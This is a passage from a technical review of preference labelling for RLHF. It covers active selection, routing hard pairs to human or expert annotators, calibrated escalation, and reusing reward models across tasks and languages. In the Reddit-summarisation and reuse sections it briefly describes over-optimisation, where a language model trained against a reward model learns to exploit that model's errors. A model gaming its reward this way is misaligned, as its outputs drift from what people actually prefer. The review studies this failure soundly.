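Much of the apparent conflict comes from the use of different baselines. The tenfold gain includes the effect of online updating, but both groups in the study by Oh and colleagues already used online updating. Their result is comparable only with the gap between Google DeepMind's two online curves, the size of which is unstated.

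The selection rule explains much of the rest. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that had already lost its advantage at 6.9 billion parameters in the 2024 comparison, so the two studies agree on this point. High entropy can mean that the model hasn't learned what people prefer, or only that the prompt has many good answers. A request for a poem, for example, has high entropy even when the model has learned what people like. A large implied gap means the model already strongly favours one response, so the label will probably confirm what it has learned. The two successful rules use an ensemble to find comparisons whose outcome is still uncertain. They also select a pair for every prompt, while APL drops prompts with low entropy and may lose useful variety.

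DPO may limit what selection can achieve. Asghari and colleagues tried online methods without a reward model and could not make them competitive. A separate reward model can apply what it learns from one label to many new responses, whereas DPO trains the language model only on the labelled pair. But SEA reduced the number of labels needed while using DPO, so DPO can't be the whole explanation.

The strength of modern models can't explain the difference either, because Gemma 9B is larger than any model that Oh and colleagues used and still benefited from selection. The Pythia models in the SEA study are much older and weaker, so the gain of 2 to 5 may not carry over to newer ones.

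Defenders of selection can therefore answer that "Random Is Hard to Beat" tested one rule, without an ensemble. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results may not extend to models with 70 billion parameters or more. But they can fairly reply that Google DeepMind's win rates come from the same simulated labeller that supplied the training signal. Their own runs show that a labeller can come to prefer a model's answers while the model gets worse at other tasks. Google DeepMind's paper also includes a mathematics problem that the full method got right and the offline model got wrong, but one chosen example can't replace a benchmark.

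An experiment could settle most of this disagreement by comparing the 100-member ensemble with random choice in the same online system, with human labels and with judges that played no part in training.

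## Experiments in sending hard cases to people and experts

With active selection, people label the chosen pairs and the rest stay unlabelled. In a routing system, an AI model labels every pair, and people or experts relabel the ones it probably got wrong.

### What a relabelled case is worth

Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs. An AI model labels each of them for one cent and gets 75% right. The developer then pays people a dollar each, or experts ten dollars each, to relabel a fraction $f$ of the pairs. If the AI's accuracy on those pairs is $a$ and the relabeller's is $q$, the share of correct labels in the whole dataset rises by

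$$f\,(q-a)$$

The table applies this with $f=10\%$. "Hard" pairs are ones on which the AI is right only half the time.

| What happens after the AI labels everything | Total cost | Labels correct | Relabelling cost per extra correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | 75% | |
| People relabel random pairs and are always right | $11,000 | 77.5% | $4.00 |
| People relabel hard pairs and are always right | $11,000 | 80% | $2.00 |
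| People relabel hard pairs and are right 80% of the time | $11,000 | 78% | $3.33 |
| Experts relabel hard pairs and are right 95% of the time | $101,000 | 79.5% | $22.22 |

If each human label costs one dollar, routing alone can't bring the cost of correcting an error below about two dollars. If the developer could identify a group of pairs on which the AI was wrong more than half the time, reversing the AI's labels there would cost nothing and leave it wrong less than half the time. Paid labels can therefore fix at most about one error for every two pairs relabelled. To lower the cost further, the system has to learn something from each correction that also fixes pairs nobody relabelled.

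Experts who cost ten times as much are worth hiring here only if ordinary annotators label fewer than about 54.5% of the hard pairs correctly. If annotators are less accurate than the AI on the pairs they receive, using their labels makes the dataset worse.

### Correcting an AI labeller in rounds

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a system from Microsoft that spreads each correction to other pairs by retraining a reward model. It works like this:

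1. An AI model, GPT-4o in the main experiment, labels every pair using short written criteria.
2. The developer fits a reward model to those labels and computes, for each pair, the score of the response the AI preferred minus the score of the one it rejected.
3. The developer sorts the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model strongly agrees with the AI's label. A negative gap means that it disagrees, even though it was trained on that label.
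4. The system reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone. People label the pairs that come next.
5. The next reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the larger gaps. Doubtful AI labels stay out of the training set.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

The method finds the cut-offs from the shape of the sorted curve. For example, if the curve bends at a gap of 2.5, above which the AI's labels look reliable, the system reverses labels with gaps below −2.5 and asks people about those just above −2.5.

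A reward model's scores can contradict its own training labels because it learns the patterns that most of them share, and a stray mistake conflicts with those patterns. These contradictions reveal only scattered mistakes. If GPT-4o consistently preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn that preference too and would give the affected pairs large positive gaps, so people would rarely see them. As a safeguard, the system also sends people a small sample, less than 0.1% of the data, from the pairs it treats as most reliable. This sample could reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task but would easily miss a moderate bias.

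Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the system on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF, 161,000 pairs) and on the 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries (TL;DR, 93,000 pairs). They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. On HH-RLHF, using 6% of the human labels raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, using 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. That is about 9,700 and 6,500 labels, or roughly a quarter of the pairs used in the rounds. The final reward model then labelled all the pairs, and new reward models trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

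The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with the model's answers before DPO, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
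| All "human" labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF's win rates were 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than those from training on all the human labels. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so these leads are suggestive but not large.

The comparison with random relabelling looks much more decisive, but it doesn't seem entirely fair. According to Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, each human label in RLTHF added 15.9 times as much test accuracy as a random one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. That implies that random relabelling gained only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR, close to what the formula above predicts. The random baseline, which they call a strawman, seems to have lacked two other parts of the method, repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI ones. A separate test suggests that these parts matter a great deal. Starting from GPT-4o mini's labels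 on HH-RLHF, the full method went from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. With the same number of targeted human labels but no repetition or filtering, it reached only 75.8%. With no human labels, it reached 75.7%. A fairer baseline would also repeat the random labels and filter the AI's labels.

### Where the "human" labels came from

Whenever this experiment called for a human label, the program looked one up in the stored dataset, as in the replays described earlier, so nobody labelled anything new. The researchers had first altered some of the stored labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels that differed from its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the altered labels as the truth in every experiment.

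Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues say they altered the labels because both datasets contain many mistakes by hurried annotators, which are hard to tell apart from the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. RLTHF would therefore collect an unusual number of wrong labels and carry the errors into later rounds. They consider this unfair to RLTHF, because annotators with less work to do would make fewer mistakes. They also tested whether the altered labels were better for training. DPO's win rate rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the altered ones on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

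That check shows that the altered labels are more useful for training a model judged by Claude, but not that the reversed labels were originally wrong. Some probably recorded a reasonable minority taste, and labels that all follow one reward model are easier to learn whether or not people would agree with them. On HH-RLHF, reversing labels raised the win rate by 4.7 points, about twice RLTHF's lead over the full set of "human" labels.

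The alteration undermines the claim that 6% to 7% of the human work is enough. The labeller was in effect a reward model trained on 100% of the human labels, so each of the 9,700 labels it supplied on HH-RLHF drew on all 161,000. Its labels were also consistent, while real annotators' labels would be much noisier. If annotators matched the altered truth on 75% of the routed pairs, as the original HH-RLHF labels did on average, and the AI's labels were correct on half of those pairs, each relabelling would add half as much accuracy as in the experiment. Training would then repeat the annotators' errors four times, along with their corrections.

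The accuracy figures need the same caution. Gleave and Irving's larger reward model matched only 64.8% of the original TL;DR labels. Their model was weaker, but 88% would be remarkable for any model predicting such noisy choices. If the test labels were reversed at the same rate as the rest, a model that matches 89.6% of the altered HH-RLHF labels could match from 65% to 85% of the original ones. It would match about 70% if its errors were unrelated to the reversals.

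The experiment gives decent evidence that the full method can find and fix an AI labeller's scattered mistakes when the person correcting it is consistent. To learn how much human work it saves, someone would have to run it with new annotators, or at least with the original labels. A later section covers some larger projects, such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), that did combine new human labels with AI ones.

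### Ignorance or disagreement

RLTHF sends people the pairs on which the reward model and the AI differ, but people also disagree on some of these pairs. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to separate gaps in an AI judge's knowledge from genuine disagreement among people.

In this method the judge predicts how a group of annotators would divide, for example 50% for each answer. A regression on labels already collected estimates how far to trust that prediction, expressed as a number of human labels. If the prediction is worth five labels and ten people have labelled the case, the total evidence is 15. Here are two cases with the same even prediction:

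| Case | Evidence from the judge | Human labels so far | Total uncertainty | Part due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | none | 1 bit | 0.13 bits |
| B | 5 | 5 for each answer | 1 bit | 0.05 bits |

The last column is the mutual information from the section on selection rules. A rule based on total uncertainty ranks A and B equally, although the next label on A would provide nearly three times as much information.

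Lail first tested the method by having a judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predict the rolls of 500 biased three-sided dice from written descriptions. He knew the true odds, so he could check each estimate. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice.

The judge's stated confidence was useless for routing. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the bias and 0.4 when it said only that the die was weighted, although the errors were about the same size. With a very informative description, the judge made almost no error but stated a confidence of 15.

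The second test used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This is a classification task, so the results are not direct evidence about preference labels. The experiment revealed between zero and ten labels per pair, and each rule then chose 10% of the pairs for more labelling. Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of prediction error, 83% more than the 8.2 removed by ranking by total uncertainty. But simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3.

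The simple rule did so well because the regression gave the judge about the same weight on every pair, equivalent to around five labels. Only the number of existing labels then distinguished the pairs, and the experiment had varied that number on purpose. In a typical preference project, no pair has any human labels when routing starts. The fewest-labels rule then can't rank the pairs, and the advantage over total uncertainty should nearly vanish unless the judge's familiarity varies widely between subjects. Lail says that no public dataset has both the variation in familiarity and the number of labels needed to test that case.

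### From a reward model to a stronger judge

Routing can also save compute. An AI judge that reasons before answering is more accurate than a reward model, especially on unfamiliar material, but far slower. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and called it only for some pairs.

Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the score gap. It was trained on 6,766 human preferences. Its last layer also computes an uncertainty

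$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top F^{-1}\phi}$$

where $\phi$ holds the features of the pair, $F$ is the information from the training labels and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. Apart from the constants, this is the quantity that APO uses to choose comparisons, so it is largest for pairs unlike the training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues chose it because a better judge can supply missing knowledge but can't settle a question on which people are split.

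They used two reward model benchmarks to compare this rule with sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 9% or 11% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
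| 24% or 27% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 43% or 44% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the 9% of pairs the reward model was least certain about worked as well as sending a random 43%, so routing by uncertainty needed about a fifth as many calls. On RM-Bench the gain was only about 1.6-fold, because the reward model was wrong so often that random calls also found many errors.

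The judge took longer on uncertain pairs. When 24% of the RewardBench pairs went to the judge, the test took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 seconds with random ones. Routing uncertain pairs still took less time to reach similar accuracy, with 89.2% in 245 seconds compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds for random pairs.

The benefit shrank once the scores were used to train a language model. With about 18% of pairs going to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.5% when pairs were sent to the judge at random and 28.1% with no judge. Differences this small could be due to chance. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding the answers to the reward model's training data, but they didn't try this.

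### Escalation with a guarantee

None of these rules tells a developer how often the labels that people never check will be wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a guarantee. The developer chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the method finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that

$$P\big(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

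The method needs a calibration set, which had 500 human-labelled pairs in the main experiments. Suppose the target is 90% agreement with people, and the judge's confidence is above some threshold on 200 of the 500 pairs. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of those 200, the observed rate is 6% and the true rate is below about 8.8% with 90% certainty, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper bound is about 10.5%, so the threshold fails. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it until one fails. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw.

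The judge can use any measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves it few cases to label. GPT-4's ordinary output probabilities were badly overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with a few choices from a different annotator, and average the five predictions. This halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people. Cheaper models judge first, and a pair moves to a stronger model only if the cheaper one isn't confident enough.

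If the strongest model isn't confident either, the system gives no label. A developer could send those pairs to people, which would require the following shares of the data:

| Dataset | Target agreement | Labelled by AI | Left for people | Reduction in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 2.3-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 2.7-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 77.6% | 22.4% | 4.5-fold |

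These reductions don't count the 500 calibration labels, and they are far below the 14- to 17-fold reduction that RLTHF reports. The experiments measured agreement with people's actual choices, and the system doesn't learn from the pairs it sends to people. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, so current ones could probably label more of the data at the same target. On Chatbot Arena, a set of real users' conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people on only 77.8% of cases when it had to label all of them.

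The promised agreement is also an average. If medical questions made up 5% of the confident cases, the judge could disagree with people on all of them and still reach 90% by agreeing with people on 95% of the rest. And the calibration pairs have to resemble the pairs the judge will label later. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by calibrating on responses from some language models and testing on responses from others. The judge still met the agreement target in more than 90% of 1,000 runs.

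Jung and colleagues also collected three to five human judgements per pair on Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of the judgements sided with the majority when the system had been confident, and 81.5% when it had not, which are the cases people would receive. The 81.5% reflects less agreement than it seems to, because if three to five people chose at random, 69% to 75% of them would still be in the majority. The pairs left for people therefore contain many near-ties, where one more label from an ordinary annotator adds little to the dataset.

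### Whether experts are worth their price

Experts cost much more than ordinary annotators. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports paying annotators five cents to compare two responses, which was expected to take 20 seconds, for a rate of nine dollars an hour. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), Surge AI recruited experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects at 250 dollars an hour. At the speeds in the timing studies, an expert's comparison would cost about four dollars for a short conversation, which takes one minute, and 29 dollars for a long answer about a document, which takes seven.

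It is harder to say how much better the labels are. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference labels usually have no correct answer to check against, and that good annotators disagree. Experts also disagree at first. Multimodal RewardBench reports that high agreement among experts was hard to achieve, and that it improved when they were told to concentrate on major errors and omissions.

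There is better evidence that ordinary online workers can be worse than an AI model at labeling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 published studies in which people sorted texts into categories. It measures agreement with those original coders by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. AI models averaged 0.33 and crowdworkers 0.20, and the models agreed more closely with the original coders in 11 of the 14 studies. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 chatbot responses. The AI model o3 agreed with their average rating at an alpha of 0.58, while a single worker agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. Some of that gap is expected, because one person's rating contains noise and individual taste that an average smooths out. Neither study used preference labels, but if $q$ is below $a$ for crowdworkers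 on those too, sending them the hard cases would do harm.

The closest comparison of experts with crowdworkers comes from Google's advertising business and also concerns classification. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, trained models to recognise ads that break a policy, such as a ban on clickbait. An AI model first labelled a large collection of ads as violations or harmless. The system grouped similar ads, looked for places where ads with different labels lay close together, and sent the nearest pairs with opposite labels to experts. It then fine-tuned the model on the experts' answers and repeated the process five or six times.

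The comparison models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model with experts, after 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model with experts, after 250 to 450 expert-labelled ads | 0.56 | 0.38 |

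The larger model had 3.25 billion parameters. A model with 1.8 billion did about equally well with either kind of data, so even for that model a few hundred examples replaced 100,000. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to bigger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the experts. They labelled the most informative ads, and nobody tested crowdworkers on those ads or experts on random ones. The share of violations also rose, from about 5% of the crowdsourced examples to about 40% of the selected ones. If we count only violations, 100 to 180 expert-labelled examples replaced about 5,000 crowdsourced ones, which is a 28- to 50-fold reduction instead of a several-hundred-fold one. A selection rule for preference pairs can't gain by finding more examples of a rare class, because preference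 datasets don't have one.

Krause and Chang had two experts rate each of 450 ads, for a total of 900 ratings. They don't report prices, but if the 100,000 crowd labels had cost five cents each, the experts would have been cheaper at anything below about $5.50 a rating, not counting the additional ads they labelled for testing. At $250 an hour, $5.50 pays for about 80 seconds of an expert's time. Krause and Chang also warn that the method reliably beat crowdsourced data only when the experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was above about 0.8. Annotators of preference labels rarely agree that well. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if each response was equally likely to be preferred.

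In specialised fields, an AI model may not do even the first round of labelling well. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three other models of its time on 1,000 multiple-choice labelling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already completed. The models matched the experts on 64% to 69% of the tasks overall, and on 43% to 87% within individual datasets. Step-by-step reasoning made them slightly worse on average. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the wide range is a reason to measure $a$ separately for each subject before deciding where experts are needed.

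Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) provide a procedure for such a check in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 cases. The test leaves out one person at a time and counts how often the AI matches the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does, and how often that person matches them at least as well as the AI does. Suppose the AI does at least as well on 80% of cases and the person on 85%, with ties counting for both. The developer can subtract a margin from the person's figure because human labels cost more. A margin of 10 points lowers it to 75%, so the AI wins if the difference is statistically significant. If the AI wins against at least half of the people, the test supports using it in their place. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried.

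A test like this takes the group's opinion as the standard, which suits some preference labels better than others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) connects the choice of annotators to what the labels are supposed to represent. In 2022, for example, Anthropic's researchers let their crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement with anyone. A pharmacist's label is far more useful than a crowdworker's if it should show which of two drug dosages is safe, but may well be less useful if it should show which of two explanations a patient finds easier to follow.

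## Experiments in reusing reward models across tasks

A developer who has already paid for labels on one task can try to make them serve again, by reusing the reward model trained on them. There are four ways to do this:

- Apply the old reward model unchanged to a new task.
- Fine-tune the old reward model on a few labels from the new task.
- Pretrain a reward model on cheap records of preference, such as votes on forum answers, and then fine-tune it on human labels.
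- Keep the reward model for the same task but replace the language model it trains.

Fine-tuning and pretraining are the same procedure. They differ only in whether the developer had to pay for the first batch of labels.

### Why an old reward model can judge new work

Reuse works to the extent that people want the same things from different texts. Suppose two responses differ by one score gap under the old task's standards and by another under the new task's, and these gaps are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. A reward model that had learned the old standards perfectly would pick the better response on the new task with probability

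$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

That is 80% for a correlation of 0.8 and 67% for a correlation of 0.5.

The overlap between preferences on different tasks can be surprisingly large. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. The model correctly predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena users' choices between chatbot responses, and a model trained on all of Stack Exchange predicted 62.8%. People who vote on mathematics answers seem to reward much of what chatbot users reward, though a model trained on Reddit votes predicted only 55.1% of the same choices.

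If the developer also fine-tunes, the old labels substitute for some new ones. Suppose they are worth $h$ labels on the new task. A project that buys $n$ new labels then performs as if it had $n+h$, so its data efficiency gain is $1+h/n$. If $h$ is 2,000, the gain is 5 at 500 new labels, 1.4 at 5,000 and 1.02 at 100,000, so reuse should help most when a project buys few new labels.

Reusing a reward model on a new task can fail in several ways. The new task may require something the old one discouraged, or the reward model may not work in the new task's language. The responses may also be so unlike its training data that its scores are unreliable. Finally, any reward model has errors, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them, which is called over-optimisation.

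### From Reddit posts to news articles

The best-known early test is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), whose labels have been reused in several later experiments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used it to judge summaries of news articles, with no new labels for training. It agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%).

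By the same calculation as for InstructGPT's annotators, 66.9% agreement between labellers would mean that each picked the generally preferred summary about 79% of the time. The reward model would have picked it about 78% of the time, making it nearly as good as another labeller. That model had 6.7 billion parameters; one with 1.3 billion agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time.

However, nobody used this reward model to train a summariser on news. The project's language model, trained only on Reddit posts, wrote the news summaries without further training. People rated them almost as highly as those of a model fine-tuned on news, but that is evidence about the language model rather than the reward model. The experiment also had no reward model trained on news labels for comparison, so it doesn't show how many news labels the Reddit labels replaced.

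The reward model's faults transferred along with its skills. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias against shorter summaries would be worse on a task where brevity matters more.

Stiennon and colleagues also demonstrated over-optimisation. They trained summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, the summaries got better at first, then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This happened on Reddit posts, the task the labels came from, and the decline could easily start sooner on a new task.

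### From one language to another

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on each of several languages and applied it unchanged to language models writing in the others. Their data were summaries in six languages, which people had rated individually as good or bad, and conversations in three languages, which people had compared in pairs. They trained some of the language models with reinforcement learning. For others they used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes many answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest.

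English and Spanish speakers then compared the improved model's answers with those of a starting model that had learned only from examples. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the improved model's answer. The fourth column averages the results for reward models from all the other languages tested.

| Task and method | Target language | Reward model from the same language | Reward models from other languages | Labels in the target language avoided |
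|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | English | 61.4 | 62.9 | 14,031 |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish | 62.7 | 64.1 | 8,741 |
| Summaries, best-of-$n$ | English | 60.9 | 57.9 | 14,031 |
| Summaries, best-of-$n$ | Spanish | 69.0 | 64.5 | 8,741 |
| Conversation, best-of-$n$ | English | 67.6 | 71.4 | 22,076 |
| Conversation, best-of-$n$ | Spanish | 56.4 | 52.0 | 13,714 |

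Reward models trained on preference labels from another language did about as well as those trained on labels from the target language. The judges evaluated only about 250 cases for each reinforcement learning result and 100 for each best-of-$n$ result, so a single win rate could be off by 6 to 10 points. The 52.0% win rate for Spanish conversation might therefore reflect no improvement.

Wu and colleagues stress that a reward model trained in another language sometimes beats one trained in the language model's own language. They suggest that a reward model picks up meaningless biases, such as favouring certain words, and that a language model can exploit these only if it writes in the same language. Their evidence for this explanation is thin, because simple word counts explained almost as much of the variation in a reward model's scores in other languages (63%) as in its own (65%). The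 human judgements look more like a tie, with the reward models from other languages ahead in three rows of the table and behind in three.

Instead of reusing a reward model in another language, developers can train a new one on translated ratings. Averaged over 30 language pairs, reward models trained on machine-translated ratings produced a win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for those reused without translation, as judged by an AI model. Reuse also requires training fewer reward models, since one serves every language.

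A reward model's accuracy barely predicted how useful it would be. The Vietnamese reward model rated 71.3% of Vietnamese summaries correctly, compared with 67.9% for always giving the most common rating. Yet of the six reward models, it produced the best English summaries when used for reinforcement learning, with a win rate of 66.2%. Across the summarisation experiments, the rank correlation between accuracy on the target language and win rate was only 0.1.

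All six languages have plenty of text online, and the underlying models' training data included all of them. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer where a good answer depends on culture. The method still needs example answers in the target language for the first stage of training. Machine-translated examples made the models clearly worse in several tests.

### Pretraining on votes

Forum votes are free, and there are millions of them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, collected 8.3 million pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. They treated the forum text with more votes as better, and preferred the version of a Wikipedia page from after an editor had removed suspected vandalism.

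They pretrained reward models on these pairs, fine-tuned them on seven other datasets, and compared each with a model fine-tuned without this pretraining. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the pretraining clearly helped models of more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, it helped less. The paper shows these gains only as curves. Only one of the seven datasets, the Reddit summaries, contained human choices between summaries. The others tested common sense and moral judgement with questions that had set answers.

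Whether the pretraining helped or hurt depended partly on what the model learned to predict. A model pretrained only to pick the better text did worse after fine-tuning than a model without this pretraining, once there were enough fine-tuning labels. Askell and colleagues suspect that it had learned trivial cues such as length. Training the model to write the better text as well as pick it fixed the problem.

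Pretraining on a full ranking can also hinder transfer, because a model that has learned one forum's order of merit may have to unlearn it for the next task. The researchers got better transfer by putting the word "good" or "bad" in front of each text and training the model to learn which word fit. This beat ordinary pairwise pretraining by 5 points at 500 fine-tuning pairs and by 2 points at 5,000. They confirmed the explanation with 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. The more they scrambled the order used in pretraining, the more labels the model needed to learn the true order, and past a certain point it needed more than a model with no pretraining.

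Wang and colleagues repeated the idea on a larger scale, pretraining models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They fine-tuned models with and without this pretraining on three preference datasets. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in per cent, adjusted for length and formatting. The last two columns average five tests in which one response is objectively correct.

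| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Arena users' choices, no pretraining | Arena users' choices, pretrained | Correctness, no pretraining | Correctness, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

The HelpSteer2 row is the most informative because trained annotators labelled that dataset carefully. Pretraining raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices on it by 1.9 points. In the 2020 summarisation project, each doubling of the labels added about 1.1 points. At that rate, a 1.9-point gain would take a little over three times as many labels, but the rate comes from other models and another task, so this estimate could be far off.

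Even without pretraining, the 7,000 pairs in the table did nearly as well as the 100,000, so the datasets differ in quality as well as size. The table therefore doesn't show that 7,000 labels with pretraining can replace 100,000 without it. The paper's own percentages are relative, so its largest gain, 14% on a coding test, is a rise from 60.75 to 69.30.

As the forum data grew, the model kept getting better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, but its predictions of subjective choices soon stopped improving. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Early in pretraining, the model correctly predicted the voters' choice in 82% of pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, the model relied less on length, but many of the people and AI judges whose choices were used in the subjective tests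 still favoured longer answers. The researchers think better annotation will improve predictions of subjective choices more than additional votes will.

They also tested the effect on a language model by training QwQ-32B with each of two reward models. Both reward models were fine-tuned on the same in-house preferences, but only one had been pretrained on the forum votes. With the pretrained one, scores rose from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 on code, but barely changed on the public AlpacaEval test.

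### Cheap data from other sources

*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on the feedback that users give in ordinary conversations with chatbots, without any annotated preference pairs. On benchmarks, its models with 4 and 8 billion parameters match or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters.

AI judges are another source of cheap labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which studies how to weight cheap labels against human ones, found that an AI judge matched the human label on 68% of 155,577 Chatbot Arena pairs. If the mismatches were random, a cheap label on an evenly matched pair would carry $(2\times0.68-1)^2$, or about 13%, of the information in a human one. Eight cheap labels, at less than a cent each, would replace one human label. But an AI judge's errors are partly systematic, and collecting more labels doesn't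 average out systematic errors.

POLAR, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, pretrains a reward model without any preference data. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, had a large pool of language models continue the same passages. For each passage, one model wrote two continuations and another wrote one. The reward model learned to score the two continuations by the same model higher than a pair by different models. This taught it to measure how similar the writing habits behind two texts are, but not which habits are good.

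Company staff ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The top response served as a reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-ranked response as closer to the reference than the third-ranked one. When the reward model is later used to train a language model, it rewards answers that resemble a reference, so every prompt must have a good reference answer.

The fairest comparison is with a reward model trained on the same 150,000 rankings but without the pretraining. The table gives InternLM3-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks after training with each 7-billion-parameter reward model.

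| Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only, no reference answers | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 60.8 |
| The same, after POLAR pretraining | 63.2 |

Pretraining therefore contributed 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. Training the language model to imitate the reference answers left its score at 56.4, so those answers alone don't explain the result. Dou and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with fewer rankings, so it shows that pretraining produced a better model from the same labels, but not how many labels pretraining could save.

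The pretraining used 912 GPUs for 175 hours, which would cost about $320,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour. The same money would buy about 320,000 labels at a dollar each, so the expense makes sense only if many projects share the resulting model. Reference answers also cost money, which Dou and colleagues name as a drawback.

### When the language model changes

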